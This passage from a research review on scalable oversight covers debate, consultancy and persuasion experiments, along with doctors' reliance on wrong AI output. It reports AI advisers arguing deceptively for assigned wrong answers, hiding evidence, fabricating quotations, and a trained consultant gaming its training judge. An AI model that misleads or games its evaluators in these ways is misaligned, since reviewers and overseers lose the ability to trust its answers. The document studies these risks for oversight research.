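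A later model misled people more often than human persuaders did. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people take a quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding, and the quiz takers for correct answers. When the persuader was assigned a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Deceptive arguments lowered that by 15.1 points when they came from Claude and 7.8 points when they came from humans.

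In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) assigned GPT-4.5 to argue against students' answers to questions about physics, probability and logic. On the last question of the first experiment, it persuaded students 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that wasn't significant. These rates are high partly because the researchers picked questions the students were unsure about. In a later experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

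These judges could use their own knowledge and had no story to ask about, so the percentages can't be compared with the 40% from human consultancy. The comparisons with human persuaders are more useful, and they reverse the 2023 ordering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 are also old by late 2026 standards. The human consultants' results are therefore a better starting point for estimating how judges would fare against a current model than GPT-4's results, which are obsolete.

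### A worst case for the adviser, not for the judge

In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael called consultancy "the stand in for RLHF". Consultancy can stand in for only part of RLHF, because dishonest consultants are instructed to be dishonest. The 40% therefore measures how easily judges are misled when someone is trying to mislead them. It does not show whether training on approval would make a model try.

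The "worst case" also applies only to the consultant. The judges couldn't read the source, but they otherwise had better conditions than most people who rate AI outputs. They knew the consultant would be wrong half the time, had unlimited time, and could ask questions and trust the quotations. For raters who expect a model to be mostly right, and so have less reason to be suspicious, 40% could be too low, even though the consultants were deliberately lying.

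In ordinary RLHF, nobody assigns the model an answer to defend. Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that RLHF is closer to a protocol in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend and is rewarded for convincing the judge. If the right answer is easier to defend, an adviser trained this way should learn to choose it, even if the adviser would otherwise deceive. A co-author of the 2023 study replied that the even split between right and wrong answers was meant to make the protocols comparable. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% accuracy by accepting everything it says, which reveals little about the value of the supervision. He added that he had never intended consultancy for practical use.

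Human judges accepted about 88% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. These results allow a rough estimate of how often an adviser who could choose which answer to defend would gain more approval by lying. If, as a simplification, judges would either always accept or always reject a given answer, they would reject the right answer on about 12% of questions. Lying would therefore rarely win more approval than honesty, since it could do so on at most those 12% of questions.

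But 88% and 40% add up to 128%, so the judge would accept either answer on at least 28% of questions. An adviser would lose no approval by defending the wrong answer to those questions. Training on such verdicts would neither push a model toward lying on them nor correct a model that already answered them wrongly. These figures come from fewer than a hundred sessions, and a less careful judge would accept both answers more often.

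## The 2024 study of AI advisers selected for persuasiveness

GPT-4 was a poor liar in the 2023 study, but it had only been given a prompt and had not been selected or trained to win. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made AI advisers more persuasive and measured the effect on judges' accuracy. Greater persuasiveness made an AI judge less accurate when one adviser argued alone, but more accurate when two argued against each other.

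The task closely followed that of Michael and colleagues, with the same kind of hidden story and software to check quotations. Each session had three rounds and at most 900 words of argument, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

### Keeping the best of sixteen arguments

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, as Sharma and colleagues had, to make an adviser more persuasive. A preference model rated several versions of each argument, and only the top-rated version went into the transcript. Like the judge, the preference model had no access to the story. In a debate, it was given each version alongside a dummy reply claiming that the other answer was better. The rating was the log of the probability it then assigned to the adviser's answer. For GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest adviser, the gains leveled off at 16 versions.

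Like RLHF, this method uses a stand-in for the judge to choose outputs, whether or not they are true. But its effect is much weaker. It can choose an argument only if it appears among the 16 versions, so any particular argument becomes at most 16 times as likely as it would be without selection. RLHF has no such fixed limit. Selection also leaves the adviser itself unchanged, so a trick that works on one story doesn't become more common on the next.

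Measuring persuasiveness doesn't require gold labels. A consultant's win rate is the share of sessions in which the judge accepts its answer, averaged over right and wrong assignments. A debater's win rate is the share of debates it wins, with each question argued twice so that both debaters defend each answer. Because that number depends on the opponent, Khan and colleagues held a tournament and converted the results into Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

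1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of debates.

### One adviser or two

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, consultants won more often as the number of versions increased. Those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, so the judge's accuracy fell.

Part of this fall follows from arithmetic. Half of the consultants argue for wrong answers, so in the notation of the approval formula their win rate is (t + f)/2, and the judge's accuracy is (t + 1 − f)/2. Accuracy therefore equals t + 0.5 minus the win rate. Since t can't exceed 1, a judge who agrees with consultants 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that Khan and colleagues' AI judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90%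 of the time. At that level t has almost no room to rise, so any further increase in the win rate has to come mostly from the judge accepting more wrong answers.

Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, and that selection lets them explore deceptive arguments. But their advisers sometimes conceded when assigned a wrong answer, even though the prompt told them not to. A preference model would give a concession a low rating, so some of the gain in persuasiveness for wrong answers may come from discarding concessions rather than from finding better deceptive arguments.

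In a debate, the judge can't accept both sides, so making both more persuasive doesn't necessarily make the judge more gullible. Khan and colleagues compared 20 debaters, built from several models with different amounts of selection and revision. Higher-rated debaters had a greater advantage when they defended the right answer. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters. The pattern also held for two other AI judges.

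This result for debate is less certain than it seems. The underlying model affected a debater's rating more than selection did, so a high rating may partly reflect skill at finding evidence in a story. Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous among debaters at GPT-4's level. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that keeping the best of four arguments seemed to raise a debater's rating but didn't significantly raise the judge's accuracy. But they used the debater model to pick the best argument. Khan and colleagues used the judge's own model, which should be better at picking arguments that persuade that judge.

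### How people judged the same kind of adviser

Khan and colleagues also tested human judges. GPT-4-Turbo was the adviser, and each argument was the best of 16. They recruited 30 people and kept 21, dropping those who often disagreed with the consensus or explained their choices poorly. They did not select judges for accuracy because they wanted a method that would work without gold labels. The judges made 953 decisions on 47 questions.

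| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

(The people who had no adviser answered a different set of questions.)

The ten-point gap between human consultancy and debate is the same size as in the 2023 study, but the evidence for it is stronger, with a p-value of 0.001 when judges read a finished transcript and 0.048 when they could ask questions themselves. Judges still did much better with a consultant than with no adviser, even though the consultant was wrong half the time.

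An accuracy of 78% means that human judges' acceptance rate was 56 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so they accepted at most 44% of wrong answers. For the AI judge, an accuracy of 54% and a win rate of 90% would mean accepting about 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones. The judge that accepted nearly every answer was also the one whose accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues didn't run a controlled comparison of how people respond to selected and unselected arguments from the same consultant.

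The researchers also tested two weaker advisers on people, built on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both were much less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo as consultants, so people respond to some of what makes an adviser strong. But the two weaker advisers produced very similar results, even though AI judges had rated them 139 points apart, enough for the stronger one to win about 69% of debates. An adviser's persuasiveness with AI judges is therefore only a rough guide to its persuasiveness with people, which matters for any training that uses an AI model in place of human evaluators.

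Human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read all 161 of these cases and tagged each with one or more causes. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In 14%, the judge went along with the consultant without any plausible evidence, and in 11%, the judge misread something or was inattentive.

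Hiding evidence had also been the main problem in the 2023 study. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists. The judges weren't responsible for some of the failures, because GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in sessions where people read a finished transcript. In debates, the most common cause of error was the honest side's poor choice of quotations, which contributed to 67% of the mistakes.

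Combining several people's verdicts on a question raised accuracy by up to ten points. But each judge saw a newly generated transcript, and the software assigned each consultant a side at random, so the combined consultancy verdicts often drew on arguments for both answers. A panel of reviewers who all read the same AI output would not get that part of the benefit.

### Checked quotations and hidden stories

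The quotation checker gave judges a large advantage. In a separate test with AI judges, accuracy was highest when advisers could only quote, lower when they could quote and argue, and lowest when they could only argue. Checked quotations therefore helped the side defending the right answer, while free argument on balance helped the wrong side. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, an adviser could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct. The trained model in Wen and colleagues' reading task similarly fabricated quotations. Error rates in consultancy would probably be higher where nobody verifies quotations.

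Hiding the story kept the judges from looking up what an adviser had left out. It also made debate look more useful. Khan and colleagues had tried debate on ten other benchmarks where the judge could see the whole question and was the same model as the debaters. On nine of them, debate did worse than one or several models answering without it. A weaker judge, Claude 2, didn't benefit from hearing GPT-4 debate either.

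In 2024, Kenton and colleagues, some of the Google researchers who later trained a model against an AI critic, tested a wider range of tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave advice on nine datasets covering reading, mathematics, logic, science and images. Four AI models, three of them weaker than the adviser, served as judges. Debate generally led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, so the difference isn't limited to one dataset of old science fiction. But when the judge could see all the information, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone. The researchers call consultancy a weak baseline because an adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to improve on.

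### When the adviser chooses the answer

Kenton and colleagues addressed this weakness by testing the protocol Roger proposed in *Open consultancy*. The adviser chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the text questions with no hidden article, and 71% of the questions with images. The judges were about as convinced when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly.

This means t and f are nearly equal in the approval formula, so approval hardly depends on accuracy. Kenton and colleagues warn that training on such verdicts could amplify the adviser's mistakes.

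The judges were also worse at catching wrong answers the adviser had chosen than wrong answers the experimenters had assigned. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because a model tends to make mistakes on harder questions, while assigned errors fall on easy and hard questions alike. If so, experiments with assigned wrong answers may underestimate how often people accept a model's own mistakes.

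But the result doesn't show that the adviser would win more approval by lying. It chose right answers on some questions and wrong answers on others, so we can't tell from similar approval rates which answer would have won more approval on the same question. On a question the adviser got wrong, the right answer might have been more convincing, and training would then have pushed the adviser toward it.

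Kenton and colleagues didn't train the adviser to choose the answer that judges would find most convincing, either. They used only the sessions from the ordinary consultancy experiment in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have given by itself. Roger raised this point in the forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and asked whether an adviser trained to be as convincing as possible would do best by defending the answer it believes. He accepted that answering this would probably require fine-tuning models.

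In open debate, where a second adviser had to oppose the first one's choice, judges were much better at noticing wrong answers but somewhat more likely to reject right ones. On the reading tasks, overall accuracy was higher without the opponent, because the adviser was usually right and judges did well to agree with it. A developer who wants to discourage convincing errors might still prefer to include the opponent, because judges who accept fewer wrong answers reward them less often.

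### Training an adviser instead of selecting its arguments

Arnesen and colleagues trained models to be persuasive instead of selecting for persuasiveness. They trained one version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, as a debater and another as a consultant, each to persuade a judge that couldn't see the story. During training, the model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and an algorithm made it more likely to produce the speech in each pair that the judge found more convincing.

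The untrained judge, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with consultants 72% of the time even before the consultants had been trained for consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the judge on people's verdicts from the earlier experiments, which made it more accurate and its confidence more reliable. This fixed the most obvious flaw in Khan and colleagues' consultancy results, which was that the judge agreed with almost any consultant.

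Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Consultancy training raised the share of sessions in which the judge sided with the consultant from 36% to 50% (52% by another figure in the paper), but had no clear effect on accuracy. It had been harmful in the earlier comparison, where the judge was more gullible.

The false positive rate can rise sharply even when accuracy is stable. Suppose that the judge's accuracy stayed at 68%, its average during consultancy training. A rise in the consultant's win rate from 36% to 50% would then mean that the share of right answers the judge accepted rose from 54% to 68%, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 18% to 32%. The total number of mistakes would stay the same because the judge, which had rejected nearly half of the right answers at the start, would now reject fewer of them. But by the false positive rate,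 the measure that Wen and colleagues emphasized, the trained consultant would look far more misleading than the untrained one.

The consultant's methods are more concerning than the accuracy figures. As training went on, it quoted about 70% less of the story, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The debater nearly doubled the amount it quoted. Arnesen and colleagues then tested both with GPT-4o, which had not been a judge in training. Win rates with GPT-4o and the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. The consultant had apparently learned habits that worked mainly on the training judge. Such habits would raise the score during RLHF but might not mislead people, and this experiment had no human judges.

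### When an opponent helps

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. Adding an opponent is an obvious safeguard, but how much it helps depends on what the opponent contributes.

In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from showing the judge the case for both answers. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant. Judging a consultant for each answer separately and combining the results raised this to 72%, and showing the judge both consultants' speeches together raised it to 75%. Debate, which also let each side respond to the other, reached 77%. Rebuttals therefore added little, perhaps because the models were bad at them or because the judge didn't use them.

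*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied tasks where the judge could see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared this setup with open consultancy, so no model had to defend an assigned falsehood.

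The critic helped in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, where the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same. This critic could endorse a good solution, unlike an opponent who must always object. Rebuttals again made no measurable difference, so a single critique was enough. On the programming problems, a second independent consultant could not replace a critic, because it added more advocacy without checking the first consultant's work.

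In the two pairings that saw no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's claims as testimony to summarize. Without a critic, one judge checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 16–31%. An unhelpful critic can evidently make a judge do less checking of its own, even if the judge's overall accuracy doesn't suffer. Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. They used no human judges and did no training on the verdicts.

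A second adviser may help some judges more by cooperating with the first than by opposing it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked together to resolve their disagreement, and this beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. Weaker judges benefited most from cooperation, while debate worked better with stronger judges, who may be better able to decide between competing arguments.

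## Studies of judges who bring their own beliefs or trust the model

The judges in the hidden-story experiments had no opinion about the story beforehand, and they knew that a consultant would be wrong half the time. People who review a real model's answers often already have an opinion and know that the model is usually right. Accepting its answers is then a sensible habit, but one that makes the occasional wrong answer harder to catch.

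### When the model is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people recruited online four two-option questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question alone, then again after chatting with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They weren't allowed to look anything up, and they typically spent about seven minutes on a question. The researchers told them the model was right most of the time. In earlier testing, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

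Participants answered correctly 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the chat. They would have reached 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

Participants did worse than if they had accepted every answer, because they rejected too few of the model's wrong answers and too many of its right ones. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. Given their overall accuracy, they must have been right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. Compared with accepting everything, correcting wrong answers raised overall accuracy by about 9 points, while rejecting right ones lowered it by about 13. Because the model gave three right answers for every wrong one, participants would have improved on its accuracy only by rejecting wrong answers at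 more than three times the rate of right ones, and they rejected them at about twice the rate.

A judge who accepts every answer would still be a bad way to train a model, because every answer would get the same reward (t and f in the approval formula are both 100%). The participants, with t at about 82% and f at about 62%, were less accurate than such a judge but would have given a more useful reward.

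Some of their successes depended on the model's weakness. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer during the chat, although it had given the wrong one beforehand. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model whose false claims are consistent.

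Before the chat, half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. The arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy (73% with them and 69% without). But on questions the model had originally got wrong, participants who read both arguments were right more often (p < 0.001), and the researchers found no matching loss on the other questions. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs replication.

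The main result conflicts with a more optimistic one from 2022. Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a model beat both the model and people working alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed that data and found that, on exam-style factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). In a replication by the original team, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8.

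They suspect that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise went along with the model. This strategy works whenever the person and the model know different things. It requires no skill at spotting bad arguments, and its advantage shrinks as models learn more. The evidence is indirect, because harder questions would lead to both longer chats and more mistakes even if cross-examination helped. The explanation also doesn't cover the 2022 study's reading-comprehension questions, where people with a model also did better but accuracy was unrelated to the number of messages.

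### Twenty minutes of research

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let participants look things up, since reviewers usually can. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions, on much the same subjects as before, over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read an answer by GPT-4, and gave their estimates again. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave final estimates. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants again knew that it was usually right.

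After this research, they were right 74% of the time, no more often than GPT-4. The half who also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, were right 73% of the time. The list may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would steer a non-expert in a useful direction.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer as they researched the question, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. This also happened among the last 39 participants, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a person who confirms several of them may become surer of the conclusion without testing it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment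 doesn't isolate the cause. On some questions, a web search may mislead people whether or not they have seen an AI's answer.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people in the main experiment, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer may help people who are weak at this research and hold back those who are strong at it. This is only weak evidence, because the group was small and the researchers recruited it separately instead of assigning people at random.

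Professional experience in medicine or law made no detectable difference in the main experiment. But only 16 participants had worked or trained in medicine and 10 in law. The analysis also combined all four subjects, so it could easily have missed a lawyer's advantage on legal questions.

### Judges who already hold a view

People who trust a model start out inclined to accept whatever answer it gives, while judges with an opinion about the subject favor one answer, which the model may or may not defend. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges with opinions on claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones. Of the 68 judges, 34 held mainstream scientific views about the disease and 34 were skeptical of them. GPT-4o, with reference sources to cite, either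 argued for one assigned answer or played both sides of a debate. The judges could ask questions over three rounds, and they completed 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges' prior views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

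According to the paper's abstract, debate produced improvements of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for skeptics. These figures are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The 4.7-point difference among skeptics isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither is the effect of judges' views on debate's advantage (p = 0.13).

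In the consultancy sessions, judges accepted wrong advice more often when they already agreed with it. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, and the judge ended up with the wrong answer in 51% of them. In another 90 sessions, the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant defended it, and the judge kept that answer in 81%. Across both groups, judges accepted about 63% of the wrong answers that consultants defended. When consultants defended right answers, judges accepted 84% of them.

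Human judges in the hidden-story studies accepted about 40% of wrong answers, though the set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison with Rahman's study. Rahman's judges had believed about half of the wrong answers they accepted from the start. An approval rate doesn't distinguish these cases from those where the consultant changed a judge's mind, so much of a model's approval for wrong answers could come from judges who already believed them.

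Consultancy also left judges with unreliable confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25, so a developer would have done better to ignore judges' stated confidence after consultancy.

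In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which people have weaker opinions. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than the advisers in the earlier studies, argued for the statements. The five experiments included 507 people, who each judged one question, but only 92 took part in the main debate experiment and 80 in consultancy.

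| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before and after | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028) even after correcting for multiple tests. But with 92 judges, accuracy after debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%, so they may have done no better than a coin flip. Accuracy rose about 19 points more with debate than with consultancy, give or take about 17, but the debate group happened to start with more wrong answers and so had more to correct.

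The consultant changed many judges' minds, but about as often for the worse as for the better. If half of the consultants defended false statements, an accuracy of 48.8% means that judges accepted false statements at least as often as true ones, so their approval was not evidence that a statement was correct. These judges also gained more confidence than the debate judges did, so asking them how sure they were would have hidden the problem.

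Confidence was more informative after a debate. Carro and colleagues combined the main debate experiment with one in which people went on to discuss the question, and found that 61% of judgments after the debate were right, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence. A developer could keep only the confident judgments, but this would discard most of the data.

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 defended false statements because researchers prompted them to, and nobody had trained them to mislead these judges. In Recchia's experiments, the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, so the experiments were closer to ordinary use, but they used much weaker models.

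### Panels and AI judges

To test whether developers could benefit from collecting several verdicts on each answer, Carro and colleagues grouped 216 people who had read debates into 72 panels of three and took each panel's majority answer. Panel accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant after correction (p = 0.028).

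The researchers assembled the panels afterwards from people in three of the experiments, so the members never met. Individual accuracy in those experiments had risen from about 48% to 59%. Panels appear to gain more than individuals partly because majority voting raises accuracy when people are usually right and lowers it when they are usually wrong. A panel would therefore help against errors that most of its members can spot, but it would do worse than a single reviewer on an answer that fools most of them.

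Group discussion didn't improve accuracy either. In one experiment, groups of two to four people discussed the question for several minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same claims as their human judges to see whether AI judges respond to arguments as people do. In consultancy, GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict 52% of the time, about what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 65% when the researchers gave GPT-4o a description of the human judge's background and beliefs about COVID-19. In debate, agreement was about 67% with or without the description.

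These descriptions also seemed to make GPT-4o a better judge of debates. Its accuracy was 69.8% without them and up to 78.5% with them, compared with 70.1% for people. But a more accurate judge doesn't necessarily imitate a human evaluator better, and a policy trained against it might learn different tricks.

Reading debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of the AI judges in Carro's study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, just short of a statistically significant change, and Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues point out that the larger models had probably already learned most of the facts. Arguments could give such judges little new information but could still lead them to abandon a right answer.

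The researchers instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one, then had them deliberate. In panels of three, 26% of minority judges who began with the true belief switched to the majority's view, as did 18% of those who began with the false one. Panels of seven copies were no more accurate than panels of three. Deliberation did help when the seven judges were different models with different personas, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

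### Whether people learn that an adviser is unreliable

People who use a model regularly might learn how far to trust it. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving advisers a track record. Participants answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four discussions, the researchers instructed the adviser to defend the right answer always, never or, in some experiments, half the time. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, and others got no feedback.

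An experiment with 420 students compared these conditions directly. About half of the students talked to GPT-4.5, and the rest received only a one-line hint. The fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser was always arguing for a wrong answer. This is how many students it talked out of the right one:

| | Adviser right on the first four questions | Adviser wrong on the first four questions |
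|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students were no less likely to be persuaded by an adviser with four wrong answers in a row than by one with a good record. The adviser with the bad record persuaded more of them, but the ten-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

Feedback greatly reduced the influence of the adviser that had been wrong, but it seems to have increased the influence of the one that had been right. Two thirds of the students who received feedback on the accurate adviser then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of students whose adviser had been just as good but who had received no feedback. Each group had only about 50 students, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Someone who has just seen an adviser proved right four times,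 partly on questions where they disagreed, has good reason to defer to it on the fifth. Feedback can therefore protect people from a model that is often wrong but make them more likely to accept the rare errors of one that is usually right.

A bad record also had less effect when people were unsure of their own answer. In an earlier experiment, 123 students received feedback and had little confidence in their answer to the fifth question. An adviser that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of them, although they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. In a matching experiment with 128 students and no feedback, advisers persuaded 88–90% of the students, regardless of record.

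The students without feedback could sometimes recognize bad arguments. In the 420-student experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it defended the right answer and 48% when it defended the wrong one. They resisted many of the false arguments but were no more suspicious of the adviser on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

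This is a problem for RLHF because evaluators often don't find out whether they were right. Even regular feedback doesn't remove the risk. Judges in the 2023 study learned the right answer after every session, and dishonest consultants still deceived many of them.

The students earned nothing for right answers, so more motivated people might have resisted more. Jones and colleagues also found that people were harder to persuade when they were more confident in a correct answer. From the combined data, they estimate that an AI adviser defending a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in the right one and 60% of people who were 90% confident. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also somewhat harder to persuade. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability made no difference, but only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the comparison is mostly between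 beginners and people who had taken a few more classes.

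## Tests of physicians and programmers given wrong AI output

Very few people in those experiments were experts on the questions they judged. Medicine has more direct tests of expert reviewers, because researchers can give doctors cases from their own specialty and score their answers against an established diagnosis. The AI in these tests was not trained to persuade doctors. Its errors were either its own mistakes or planted by researchers. A model trained on doctors' approval might make errors that are harder to catch.

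### Doctors who saw an answer and its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. Three of the doctors were still residents, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. The doctors answered alone, then saw the answer chosen by CORA, an AI system running on an open model from Meta. CORA showed the textbook and guideline passages it cited but gave no argument for its choice. The doctors rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The session took an estimated 20 to 30 minutes, less than two minutes a question, and the researchers told the doctors not to consult anyone or anything else.

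Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. To see how well they told good advice from bad, the researchers used two measures:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these cases in which the doctor switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the doctor kept the right answer.

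A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both measures, while someone who always follows the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The doctors scored 64.3% (110 of 171 cases) on the first and 64.6% (31 of 48) on the second, so they gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted it. They also gave up six right answers that CORA agreed with, but those were only about 1% of the cases where both were right, so random changes of mind probably explain few of the 17.

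For comparison, judges in Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions who began with the right answer kept it 49% of the time. Those judges faced a consultant who argued back, whereas the doctors saw only an answer and some passages.

RSR leaves out cases where the doctor and the AI were both wrong, even though a doctor who makes the same mistake as the AI will also approve its answer. The study's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors were right on their own in 48 of those 92 but ended up right in only 31, so their final answer was wrong in 66% of them. Their false positive rate was therefore at most 66%, and it was lower if some of them chose a different wrong option from CORA's. When CORA was right, they ended up right about 90% of the time. Like the non-experts in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, they would have been more accurate if they had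 accepted every AI answer, since CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions.

Their resistance to wrong answers varied greatly with how they rated the citations. When they judged that none of the passages supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they judged that at least one passage supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 (35%). They also adopted CORA's right answers more often when the passages seemed to support them (77% compared with 34%).

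No source could truly have supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues note that a passage can cover the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. The verified quotations in the hidden-story experiments had the same weakness.

The gap between 92% and 35% doesn't prove that citations caused the doctors to defer. The researchers didn't vary the citations, and the doctors rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor already inclined to accept that answer may have judged the cited passages more favorably. The sample is also small, so the true figure behind the 35% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues propose a better test, in which researchers would pair right and wrong answers with supporting, merely relevant, contradictory or no evidence.

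### Errors planted in a chatbot's diagnoses

A randomized trial gives firmer evidence that wrong advice changes doctors' decisions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and optional recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% read the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

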